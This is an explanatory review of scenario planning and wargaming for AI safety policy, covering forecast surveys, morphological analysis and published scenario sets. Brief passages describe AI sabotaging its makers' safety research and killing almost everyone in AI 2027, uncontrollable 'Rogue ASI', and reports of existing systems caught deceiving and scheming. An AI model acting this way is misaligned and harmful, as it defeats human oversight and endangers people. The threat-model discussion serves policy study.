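# Scenario analysis for AI safety research and policy: methods, evaluation, staffing and funding

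## What scenario analysis is and why AI planners use it

Scenario analysis, also called scenario planning, is a way of preparing for a future that nobody can predict well. Planners describe several possible futures, work out how their options would do in each, and compare the results. Sometimes one option does well in every future, but more often planners find decisions where the right choice depends on which future occurs. Strategists developed the method in the 1960s, and large companies adopted it later. People who plan AI safety research and policy now use it in two ways. They write scenarios and test plans against them, and they run simulation games in which participants play governments and AI companies in a crisis or a race.

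### Terms

A *scenario* is a description of a possible future that planners use to prepare, even if they don't think it is the most likely one. An example is "AGI arrives within five years and nobody knows how to control it." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, though definitions vary.) A *forecast* is a statement of how likely an event is or when it will happen, such as "There is a 10 percent chance of AGI within five years." When people discuss a scenario, they argue about what they would do if it happened rather than whether a prediction is right.

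Scenarios differ in their *strategic parameters*, which are uncertain features of the world, such as the speed of AI progress, that affect which plan is best. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI risk, takes the term from the governance researcher Matthijs Maas. Convergence's examples include the time until transformative AI and the difficulty of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend). The economist Anton Korinek varied a single parameter, the time until AGI, to build three scenarios: business as usual, AGI in about 20 years, and AGI in about 5 years.

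The AI company Anthropic did the same with the difficulty of making AI safe. It planned two lines of work, techniques that make systems safer and tests of how safe they are, and asked what each would be worth in an optimistic, an intermediate and a pessimistic world. The tests would confirm that the techniques worked in the optimistic world, and would be used to convince others of the danger in the pessimistic one, where the techniques fail. Planners can also vary several parameters at once and lay out the combinations in a grid. One planner may be able to change a parameter that another has to take as given. For example, a government can change international safety standards, while a start-up can do little about them.

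To score a plan within a scenario, a planner needs some idea of what failure and success look like. A *threat model* describes a path by which AI could lead to catastrophe. For example, two companies racing for the lead might each cut their safety tests until one releases a system it cannot control. A *theory of victory* describes a path by which the world avoids catastrophe, such as a treaty that keeps every state from training dangerous systems until researchers know how to make them safe. Convergence Analysis finds much less published work on theories of victory than on threat models, but suspects that theories of victory are better guides, since it is easier to design a plan to reach one outcome than to avoid a whole set of them. It also wants the success they describe to last. If a treaty holds the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent a year, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about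 63 percent, so a theory of victory that ends in a low but constant risk only delays catastrophe.

A *tabletop exercise* is a guided session in which people take roles and talk or play through an unfolding scenario. The best documented AI example is Intelligence Rising, in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of the game.

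### Origins

Gruetzemacher and colleagues trace scenario analysis to the 1960s and to Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, the American research organisation. In its most famous success, Royal Dutch Shell, whose planners had been working with scenarios, came through the 1973 oil crisis much better than its competitors. Pierre Wack, who had led that work, described it in two articles in 1985, and the business world took notice. The story is rather weak evidence that scenario analysis works, because it concerns one company in one crisis, an insider told it, and nobody counted the companies that wrote scenarios and did badly.

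Wargames have a separate history in the training of military officers, and by the 1960s analysts were using them to explore nuclear catastrophes. Much of the expertise is still in military universities and think tanks, each with its own practices, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues know of no authoritative review of the techniques. Someone who commissions a game therefore buys a particular team's experience more than a standard method. AI wargames are more recent. Researchers from Oxford and Cambridge first tried an unstructured role-play of AI strategy in July 2017, which led to Intelligence Rising.

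### Why forecasts were not enough

In late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues about when human-level AI will arrive (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). One question, with 1,714 answers, was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast reached 50 percent in 2047. A separate question, with 774 answers, was about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. That forecast reached 50 percent in 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart.

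Differences in how the two questions were presented may explain part of that gap. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume no major disruption to science, and the question about occupations followed a series on particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made people more cautious. But Grace and colleagues also ran a test that held the definition of high-level machine intelligence constant. They asked half of the respondents for the years by which they would put the chance of it at 10, 50 and 90 percent, and the other half for the chance by fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The 50 percent point was 17 years away in the first version and 34 in the second. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, and the 2047 figure blends them with equal weight.

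The forecasts also change between surveys. The date for tasks moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, but then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method (2025) defends the survey's sampling at length, and with good reason, but still recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

Professional readers can misread the wording too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review of the field (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), describes the 2116 estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the question included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

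Surveys collect quick answers from people with no training in forecasting. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 tested whether skill, time and argument would do better. Its 169 participants were specialists in AI, pandemics, nuclear war or climate, and "superforecasters", generalists with unusually good records of prediction. They had incentives to persuade each other. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

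The Forecasting Research Institute, which had organised the tournament, followed it up in 2023 with a smaller project on AI alone. It recruited 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, more than 160 times the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 percent. The institute had picked the two groups because they disagreed, so the gap overstates the spread among informed people in general. Even so, a minister who consulted two well-qualified advisers could get estimates this far apart.

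The forecasters' track records so far give planners almost no help in deciding whether to believe the sceptics or the worried about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Over all 38, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and a person's accuracy had no correlation with their views on long-run risk. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of it, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, and specialists 24.6 percent. One of the four was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025 and which superforecasters had put at 2.3 percent.

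One-year forecasts look better. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a survey in which people predicted the AI developments of 2025. Their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability), too low on the growth of AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care. This respectable result is a reason to keep using short-range forecasts, but it does not carry over to questions about decades.

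In newer long-range forecasts, experts and superforecasters now nearly agree on dates for AGI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May of that year, both groups gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. But the experts' median forecasts put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and another quarter after 2065, and a research funder would want very different programmes for those two cases.

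Forecasts of a single, well-defined achievement have also differed widely. The researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave AI an even chance of being able to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30 percent.

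### Forecasts as raw material for scenarios

For these reasons, Sarma and colleagues advise planners to treat forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around". Their model is defence planning, in which American officials prepare for a war over Taiwan, or for another attack like that of 11 September 2001, without first agreeing on how likely it is. The officials ask whether the event is plausible, whether it would matter a great deal, and whether it would require preparation that nobody has made. The review applies the same three tests to AI futures, including those in which AGI comes soon.

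Forecasting is still useful under this advice. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and capital investment as highly robust, and specific dates for AGI as the opposite. Disagreement among forecasters also helps planners choose which futures need a scenario. The review sorts expert opinion into three camps. "Scaling maximalists" expect larger versions of today's systems to reach AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think that new ideas must come first and place AGI anywhere from the 2030s to the 2050s or later. "Economic skeptics" may accept an early date for the technology but expect the economy to change slowly, with transformation in the 2040s or later. A planner can turn each camp's view into a scenario and examine how any policy would do if that camp were right.

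Writing a scenario resolves part of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive. Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will first exist, while economists forecast its effect on the economy, and both may call their subject AGI. A computer scientist can predict AGI by 2030 and an economist can predict no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both can be correct. A scenario has to describe what has happened by when, so its author has to distinguish the two events.

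The comparison with Taiwan has limits. Defence planners know the geography, the forces on each side and the course of earlier wars, which gives them some basis for calling an invasion plausible. AGI has no precedent, and people's sense of what is plausible varies about as much as their forecasts do. The review synthesises other people's research, and language models wrote most of its prose, with humans directing and checking it. Its argument about planning can be judged by its reasoning, but anyone who needs one of its figures should check the original source.

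### Can scenarios guide a choice without probabilities?

A sceptic will say that scenario analysis doesn't produce decisions. Money spent on one scenario can't be spent on another, and without probabilities there seems to be no way to weigh them. "Plausible and consequential" is also a loose criterion for choosing scenarios. Sarma and colleagues concede that someone can defend almost any amount of precautionary spending by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

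Convergence Analysis argues that planners should use scenarios first and forecasts second. An ideal strategy would work in every scenario, and the probabilities would not matter. But most strategies work in some scenarios and fail in others, so the planner has to ask which group of scenarios is more likely. Comparing strategies across scenarios produces the question that forecasters should answer.

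A made-up example shows how much this narrows the problem. Suppose a funder can pay either for quick safety fixes to existing systems or for a long programme of basic research. If AGI comes within ten years, the fixes are worth 6 (on any scale one likes) and the programme 1. If it comes later, the fixes are worth 3 and the programme 5. Write p for the probability that AGI comes within ten years:

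- value of the quick fixes: 6p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 3p
- value of the long programme: 1p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p

The two are equal when p = 2/7, or about 29 percent. The funder therefore doesn't need a date for AGI, only a judgment about whether the chance of an early arrival is above or below 29 percent. If the available forecasts range from 35 to 70 percent, the funder can buy the quick fixes without waiting for the forecasters to agree. If they range from 10 to 50 percent, better forecasting might be worth paying for. The values are also guesses, and changing them moves the threshold. If the fixes are worth 4 in the late scenario instead of 3, it drops to 17 percent.

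Forecasts are also more useful when they show how outcomes depend on the decision. Sarma and colleagues point out that telling an official an event has a 20 percent chance reveals little about whether any particular action would change that number. They would rather have forecasters estimate how the outlook would change under different investments or diplomatic moves, and have planners name in advance the developments that would make them reconsider.

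The sceptic is right about scenarios used alone, but much less so about scenarios whose open questions are passed to forecasters. When a decision depends on whether the risk of catastrophe is closer to 20 percent or to 0.12 percent, scenario analysis can show that the dispute matters but cannot settle it. Two officials with identical forecasts may also choose differently because they value the outcomes differently. Still, planners cannot avoid guessing. As AI Impacts observes, a government that decides whether to rush a technology or regulate it is already betting on the size of the benefits and harms. Scenario writers make a similar bet when they pick four futures to write up, because the futures they leave out get no weight.

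### Choosing between written scenarios and games

A written scenario is the easiest tool to circulate. Hundreds of people can read it, object to a particular step and send corrections. Its weakness is that one author decides what every government and company does. In a game, other people make those decisions and may do things the author would never have thought of. Gruetzemacher and colleagues divide games by scale into decision games, tabletop exercises and full-scale games that last several days.

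| Tool | Time to run | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Written scenario | Reading time, plus any discussion | A day or so for a sketch, months for a detailed narrative |
| Decision game | One to two hours | The least of the three kinds of game |
| Tabletop exercise | About two hours to half a day | More than a decision game |
| Game of several days | Days, sometimes more than a week | Months, up to a year or longer |

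In a decision game, a facilitator gives participants a short description of a situation and a list of questions about what they would do, then asks for their reasons. The decisions usually don't affect what happens next, so nobody has to work out their consequences, and the game works almost as well online. This makes decision games an easy way to collect expert reasoning or to find out which scenarios deserve a longer game.

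In a tabletop exercise the situation develops, often in response to what the players do, and one facilitator can usually manage it. RAND's Day After exercises, for officials facing an AI crisis, take about two hours. Intelligence Rising takes longer, with 43 sessions totaling almost 200 hours of play, or between four and five hours each. Full-scale games are the best at modelling complex interactions between many parties, but they cost more because they need a staff of referees, facilitators and note-takers and take experts away from their work for days. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend weighing planning time against the realism of the simulated world and the detail of the data, and do not assume that the largest game is best.

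Length should depend on purpose, and a 2020 review by Elizabeth Bartels, a specialist in policy games, distinguishes four purposes. A game of *system exploration* shows how experts understand a problem and think it might develop. It could bring together chip makers, cloud companies and export officials to explore how they think a ban on selling advanced chips would play out. A game of *alternative conditions* compares decisions made in different circumstances. Its designers might run the same AI crisis twice, once with two years' warning and once with two weeks', and keep everything else the same. A game of *innovation* looks for options that nobody has yet proposed, so its rules have to leave players free to invent. A game of *evaluation* judges players' decisions against a standard that the designers have to set before play begins, such as whether a crisis team told the right ministries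 in time.

All four purposes depend on collecting data. Many games are instead meant to teach their players, and Intelligence Rising is mainly a game of this kind. A client who wants both data and teaching has to plan for both, because records suffer when teaching comes first. For example, the facilitators of Intelligence Rising had a standard form for writing up each session but completed it for 17 of the 43 sessions.

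## Building a set of scenarios from the main uncertainties

Before a team can write scenarios or design a game around one, it has to turn a long list of unknowns into a handful of futures. Most published AI scenario sets follow some version of this procedure:

1. Fix the decision the scenarios should inform and the date they run to.
2. List the strategic parameters that could change that decision.
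3. Choose a few values for each parameter, defined sharply enough that two people would agree on which one had come true.
4. Combine the values. Each combination is a candidate scenario.
5. Discard the combinations that contradict themselves.
6. Pick a small number of the rest.
7. Write them up.
8. Ask outsiders what is wrong or missing, and revise.

Step 4 is arithmetic, but steps 2 and 6, which affect the result most, are mostly judgment. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other safety-critical industries, lists this reliance on judgment among the limitations of scenario analysis. The method comes with no guidance on how to choose and combine the driving forces, so the result depends heavily on who takes part.

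### Decision, horizon and parameters

A scenario's time horizon depends on the decision it will inform. A ministry writing a crisis plan needs scenarios that cover months, while a funder of doctoral training needs ones that cover a decade or more. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* recommends that AI companies write scenarios for several time frames, from the next few months to several years, and separate ones for emergencies.

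The best documented choice of parameters is in *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios for policymakers published in 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank. CFG staff started with 25 parameters that could change very large decisions, such as where billions in investment go or whether states sign an agreement. They cut the list to nine by considering each parameter's place in the chain of cause and effect. They dropped public backlash as too early in the chain, because it matters mainly by making a slowdown or a treaty more likely, and a treaty was already on the list. They dropped job losses as too late in the chain, because these depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become. The staff wanted parameters that vary as independently as possible, because two that always move together add combinations but no new futures.

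CFG gave each of the nine parameters two values, yes and no, and defined what counts as a yes. "Automated AI R&D" means that AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold. A "clear front-runner" is at least a year ahead of its competitors. A "multilateral AI safety agreement" must bind at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China. With definitions like these, a reader in 2028 can check which scenario the world is in. The drawback of using two values is that a lead of eleven months counts the same as no lead.

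### From three scenarios to fifteen million

The smallest useful set varies one parameter. Korinek's December 2023 article for economic policymakers, for example, presents three scenarios that differ in the time until AGI. In the business-as-usual scenario, AI automates some cognitive work, but the workers it displaces move into jobs that are more productive on average. In *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), slides for the Joint Vienna Institute, Korinek gave each scenario a probability above 10 percent, which is a sensible threshold for including a scenario in such a small set. The article calls the 20-year scenario the "baseline", a less sensible choice because readers tend to take a baseline for a forecast.

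A common next step is a grid of two parameters. Katzke, who reviewed these methods for Convergence Analysis, crosses Korinek's three dates with Anthropic's three levels of difficulty in making AI safe, which gives nine scenarios. One person can still think through all nine, and the grid shows that which date is better can depend on how hard alignment is. Most people worried about safety would prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in five, because researchers would have more time. But if alignment is easy, the extra time helps little and delays the benefits, so the earlier date might be better.

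Planners lose this information when the number of combinations grows and they consider one parameter at a time instead. The legal scholar Shin-Shin Hua and the AI governance researcher Haydn Belfield asked whether EU competition law would still work against AI developers. The version of their study that Katzke reviewed has four parameters with three values each and one with six, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations. That is far too many to reason through, and they assessed the parameters separately. Their shorter article, *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (2022), also assesses its six parameters one at a time, holding everything else equal.

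Hua and Belfield conclude that more capable AI would weaken enforcement, since a company could use it to conceal a cartel, while a single dominant developer would make enforcement easier, since regulators could more readily prove market power. A regulator should probably worry most about a single dominant developer that also has very capable AI, and two separate conclusions pointing in opposite directions don't settle that case. Hua and Belfield do warn that a monopolist could accumulate wealth and power in ways that hurt enforcement, but they would have had to examine the combination to say how much.

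Large expert surveys also don't show how likely risks are to occur together. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how severe the harm from each of 24 kinds of risk would be over five years, once under business as usual and once with pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures. They rated each risk separately. A planner cannot use those ratings to work out the likelihood of a scenario that combines AI-enabled cyberattacks with a collapse of trust in public information, because the two could easily have a common cause.

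Convergence Analysis estimates that planners can reason straightforwardly about scenarios with up to about four to six parameters, depending on how many values each parameter has. With more parameters, they need a method for handling combinations they won't examine individually.

### General morphological analysis

The usual method is general morphological analysis. Its central step is a *cross-consistency assessment*, in which analysts check pairs of values, rather than whole scenarios, for contradictions. They then discard every scenario that contains a contradictory pair.

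Suppose a government is deciding how to spend its AI safety budget and settles on four parameters with three values each:

- arrival of AGI: within 5 years, in 5 to 20 years, or later
- difficulty of alignment: easy, hard, or unsolved
- leading developers: one company, several companies, or rival state projects
- international rules: none, voluntary standards, or a binding treaty

There are 3⁴ = 81 combinations. The analysts decide that if AGI arrives within five years, states could not conclude a binding treaty before it. That pair of values appears with each of the three levels of difficulty and each of the three kinds of developer, so excluding it removes 3 × 3 = 9 scenarios and leaves 72. They then decide that rival state projects would not coexist with a binding treaty. That pair also appears in 9 scenarios, but 3 of them have AGI within five years and were already excluded, so this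 removes 6 more and leaves 66.

Checking pairs of values saves little work in a set this small. Four parameters form six pairs of parameters, each with nine pairs of values, so the analysts make 54 judgments instead of reading 81 scenarios. The saving grows with the number of parameters, because *n* parameters of *v* values each give *v*ⁿ scenarios but only *v*² × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of values. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022), the largest AI example, uses 14 parameters, which give vastly more scenarios than pairs of values.

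| Set | Values of the parameters | Combinations | Pairs of values to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek's dates for AGI | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The same dates with Anthropic's levels of difficulty | 3 × 3 | 9 | 9 |
| The government's budget | 3⁴ | 81 | 54 |
| Hua and Belfield | 3⁴ × 6 | 486 | 126 |
| Kilian and colleagues | 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ | 15,116,544 | 981 |

Analysts usually question exclusions too little. Excluding the pair on the plausible assumption of "no treaty within five years" removes a ninth of the scenarios, including all those in which a disaster leads to a quick treaty. Governments might move very fast after an AI disaster. It is safer to exclude a pair only when the two values contradict each other by definition, and to write down the reason for any exclusion that depends on a view of how politics works. Pair checks can also miss a contradiction among three values when any two of them are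 compatible.

### How Kilian and colleagues got to four scenarios

The 14 parameters in this study cover the technology (such as its capability and how suddenly it improves), its social setting (such as the race between states), and the means of controlling it. The text gives a total of 47 values, a figure Convergence Analysis repeats. But the study's definitions list 46, and those 46 yield 15,116,544 combinations.

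Kilian and colleagues first surveyed people in AI research, risk analysis and government about how likely each value was and how large its impact would be. They received 79 surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact, which many respondents found harder to judge. Next they removed inconsistent pairs and gave every remaining pair the average of its two values' scores. AGI, for example, scored 0.74 for impact and 0.51 for likelihood. A "competitive takeoff", in which states and companies knowingly race through a period of rapid change, scored 0.50 and 0.55. The pair therefore received about 0.6 for impact and 0.53 for likelihood. In a third step they mapped the correlations between values as a network, to find groups of values that were closely linked. They then ran k-means, an algorithm that sorts data into however many groups the user asks for, and it divided 1,120 scored pairs into four groups.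 The last step was to write a scenario for each group:

- *Balancing Act*: countries turn inward, progress is slow, and advanced AI is more than 40 years away.
- *Accelerating Change*: a few technology giants in the West take over one industry after another, faster than institutions can adjust.
- *Shadow Intelligent Networks*: general intelligence develops out of many AI agents communicating with one another.
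- *Emergence*: a secretive project outside the West, in the middle of an arms race, produces AI that improves itself beyond human level within days.

The set is varied and readable, and anyone starting a new project could use the 14 parameters and their definitions as a checklist. The numbers behind it provide much less support than they seem to. The algorithm sorted only pairs of values, so nobody examined the 15 million combinations. The list of 1,120 pairs is also too long, because the 46 values form only 981 pairs across different parameters. The list must therefore repeat some pairs or include pairs of values from the same parameter.

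The likelihood scores can't be used as probabilities either. Respondents gave 0.42 to advanced AI in under 20 years, 0.66 to 20 to 40 years and 0.43 to more than 40 years. These outcomes are close to mutually exclusive, but their scores add up to 1.51. Averaging the scores to rate a combination of outcomes adds another error. If AGI has a probability of 0.51, AGI together with a competitive takeoff can't have a probability of 0.53, because a combination can't be more likely than any of its parts.

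A bigger problem is that k-means groups pairs with similar scores, and similar scores are no evidence that two things would happen together. Respondents thought a fast takeoff would have a very large impact (0.88), and that the impact would be far larger if advanced AI came from the Asia-Pacific region (0.66) than if it came from the United States or Europe (0.20). This is probably partly why the most frightening scenario takes place in Asia. A planner could read *Emergence* as a finding that sudden breakthroughs are more likely there, but nothing in the survey supports that.

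Even with better statistics, the four scenarios would depend on the respondents. Convergence Analysis points out that the clusters describe expert opinion, so they predict the future only as well as experts do. Some respondents came from alignment forums, and respondents who reported only basic knowledge rated the values rather haphazardly. The survey also dates from 2022, just before the sharp shift in the Grace survey's forecasts. Experts' ratings are a good way to find out which futures people in the field already have in mind, but a poor basis for deciding which futures to leave out.

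### Causal maps

Another way to handle many parameters is to draw how they affect one another. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, by Clarke and colleagues, has 26 parameters, each with its own sub-parameters, connected by arrows that eventually lead to the probability of an existential catastrophe. Analysts can enter a policy as a change to one parameter and follow the arrows to see what else it changes, including that probability. With a grid, they set each parameter separately, remove the impossible combinations, and then have to work out how each remaining scenario affects the risk.

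Convergence Analysis considers the approach fragile because it takes a lot of work up front, all of which has to be right. Safety engineers have moved away from simple chains of cause and effect for similar reasons. For most teams, a rough map on a whiteboard is worth the effort, but a complete one probably isn't. CFG's staff did something close to this when they sorted their 25 parameters into upstream, core and downstream.

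### Three recent sets

#### The Centre for Future Generations

CFG's nine yes-or-no parameters give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. CFG publishes four quite different kinds of rules for discarding some of them. One removes a contradiction among three values: a developer cannot be a year ahead of everyone while the United States is less than a year ahead of China, unless an international agreement has produced a joint project. Another removes futures in which powerful open-weight models (models anyone can download) exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale. CFG considers such futures plausible but left them out because misuse matters more to policymakers. A third drops the question of whether alignment methods work in any future without automated AI research, because CFG reasons that AI would then be less dangerous.

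The fourth rule excludes an arms race between the United States and China in any world where AI has not yet automated AI research, on the assumption that governments would have too little reason to race. That assumption is doubtful, because the United States started its atomic bomb project partly out of fear of a German one, years before anyone knew that a bomb would work. Under CFG's definition, projects of more than $10 billion on each side count as an arms race, and governments could easily spend that much without knowing whether the projects would succeed.

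Together the four rules remove about three-fifths of the combinations and leave 210. The staff sorted these into about ten groups by judgment, asking whether each variation would change what a policymaker should do. The printed code for open-weight models excludes those with weak guardrails, which is the case CFG meant to keep, so anyone reusing the rules should follow CFG's explanations and definitions instead of the printed codes.

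The staff wrote the scenarios year by year. Several share an opening and then divide at a particular event, which makes them easier to compare. Each also includes estimates of the largest training run and of how far AI has automated AI research. The largest training run initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in the *Plateau* scenario and 3.5 a year in *Take off*. CFG considered assigning probabilities to the scenarios but decided against it.

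Twenty outside experts, none of them directly employed by an AI company, reviewed the drafts. In the first draft, the arms race between the United States and China ended in open conflict. Reviewers thought a long, armed stand-off was also possible, so CFG wrote both endings. CFG also had to respond to events during the project, which ran from August 2024 to April 2025. The outcome of the 2024 US presidential election, one of the original 25 parameters, became known, and CFG rewrote the end of another scenario after the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong models.

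#### RAND's eight futures

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) assumes that AGI is possible and transformative, and presents a scenario for each of the eight combinations of two parameters. The first parameter is whether one actor leads the development of AGI or several race closely. The second is whether AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development halts. In *The New '90s*, for example, the United States leads alone and benefits. In *Cold War 2*, several countries develop AGI and America's adversaries gain the most. In *Mushroom Cloud Computing*, war stops a leading project.

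The team reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and foreign policy thinkers, and revised them. They chose scenarios for their impact, accepting that some were improbable. Most interviewees were AI experts, and the team acknowledges that the scenarios may therefore give too much weight to technical factors and reflect the interviewees' blind spots.

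Unusually, one of this grid's parameters is an outcome. Planners normally describe the conditions and then work out who gains, but this grid specifies the winner in advance. By itself, it can't show whether centralised development is good for the United States, because it includes a scenario for each answer. The list of assumptions after each story is more useful. In the story where a coalition of democracies comes out ahead, the authors assume that the United States keeps its lead in research and talent, and that companies earn enough from AGI to keep investing. This is closer to backcasting, where planners start from an outcome and ask what would have produced it, and the report is most useful when read that way.

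The two parameters also affect each other, as Pavel and colleagues acknowledge. If training becomes cheap, more actors can build AGI, and the United States will find it harder to dominate. When parameters affect each other, a full grid gives equal space to cells that may differ greatly in likelihood.

#### CIGI and the Privy Council Office

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa for a day. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes how the organisers used three parameters with a horizon of 2030: the speed of progress, with five options from a stall to superintelligence; whether people can control AI; and whether there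 are one, two or many leading developers. One day was enough because the organisers had built the scenarios beforehand and sent participants a background paper.

From the 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations they took five:

- *AI Stall*: progress stops, but AI spreads through the economy.
- *Precarious Precipice*: AI is strong but short of AGI, and mostly under control.
- *Hypercompetition*: two or more actors have superintelligence that they can control.
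- *Hyperpower*: one actor does.
- *Rogue ASI*: nobody can control it.

The organisers favoured extreme futures because governments neglect them. They merged a plateau in AI progress with continued fast growth because people living through a plateau would not know whether it would last. They kept a scenario in which humans control superintelligence, which they think very unlikely, because some companies and governments are aiming for it. They skipped AGI and went straight to superintelligence, arguing that many copies of a human-level system running at high speed would soon produce a superintelligent one.

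That last choice depends on a contested view of how AI will develop. Someone who expects AI to stay near human level for ten years will find no scenario to plan with. The set also has no scenario centred on AI that people can't control but that is well short of superintelligence, even though Cass-Beggs and da Mota report that researchers have already caught existing systems deceiving and scheming. Because the reasons are in print, though, a reader can see both gaps and fill them, which few published sets allow.

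### Sets by governments and international bodies

Other official sets use a looser method. *Foresight on AI* (2026), from the Canadian government's foresight office, Policy Horizons Canada, contains four scenarios that were not built from a grid. The staff drew on 20 insights they had already published, a literature review, and conversations with officials and AI experts. They present the results partly as comics and mock documents, such as an insurer's 2035 letter telling a customer about the settlement of a lawsuit over its faulty AI pricing. These formats may well reach officials who would not read a table of parameters.

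In the first scenario, AI is part of every public space; in the second, people rely on AI companions; and in the third, unreliable AI makes decisions about everyone. All three could happen in the same country in the same year. They are useful for discussing how AI might affect society, but a planner who wants to know whether a policy would work in different futures needs scenarios that exclude one another.

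Economic institutions have also begun to do this work. The IMF's *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares policies across scenarios for how AI spreads through the economy. It came out of a workshop and scenario exercise held with the University of Virginia in December 2025. According to CFG, the British government used morphological analysis for its AI scenarios for 2030, which CFG took as support for its own choice of method.

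### Surprises and shared blind spots

CFG, RAND and the Ottawa organisers all made the number of leading AI developers a parameter, and all gave rivalry between the United States and China a central place. These may be the uncertainties that matter, but the agreement is limited evidence of that because the three teams did not work independently. CFG's reviewers included the CIGI report's two authors, a RAND manager whom Pavel and colleagues thank for his support, and two members of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the detailed single scenario AI 2027. The CIGI report cites CFG's scenarios, AI 2027 and a 2024 OECD study. A few dozen people have read one another's drafts, and anything they have all overlooked will be missing from every set.

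Step 5 adds to the problem, because analysts discard whatever looks implausible to them. Pavel and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling's foreword to a book on Pearl Harbor: "There is a tendency in our planning to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable." No procedure can produce a complete list of surprises, because even a grid with 15 million cells contains only combinations of the things its authors put on the axes.

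Some simple habits help a team notice what its scenarios leave out. The team can keep a record of the combinations it discarded and why, and have someone who took no part in the work argue for bringing one back. It can recruit a few reviewers from outside the AI field, such as a historian of arms control or an official who has managed a banking crisis, and, before showing them the drafts, ask which scenario is missing. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list the variables they left out, including a pandemic, a trade crisis and a global conflict, and invite readers to use them to vary the scenarios. Adding a pandemic to *Precarious Precipice* takes about an hour and shows whether a plan depends on officials having nothing else to deal with.

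## Writing one detailed scenario

A team can pick one future and describe it month by month instead of outlining several. The best-known example is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI systems that speed up its own research. China steals one of them early in 2027. Over the rest of that year, OpenBrain's systems advance from automating programming to surpassing people at every intellectual task. Staff find signs that the newest system is sabotaging their safety research, and a committee of executives and officials votes on whether to slow down.

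The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues as before, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design, which works.

### How the authors wrote it

Eli Lifland, a forecaster, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, started work on the scenario in early 2024. Thomas Larsen joined them about six months later, and the three spent another nine months on it, with part-time help from Romeo Dean on computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. Lifland describes the work in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, and thinks Alexander's rewriting was probably a very large part of the scenario's success.

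The authors drafted the first period, up to mid-2025, then worked out what would follow, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. They ended up with the race ending, though they hadn't aimed for any particular one. They added the slowdown ending afterwards, starting from roughly the same premises, because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. It was harder to write, and readers should probably trust it less because the authors knew in advance how it had to end.

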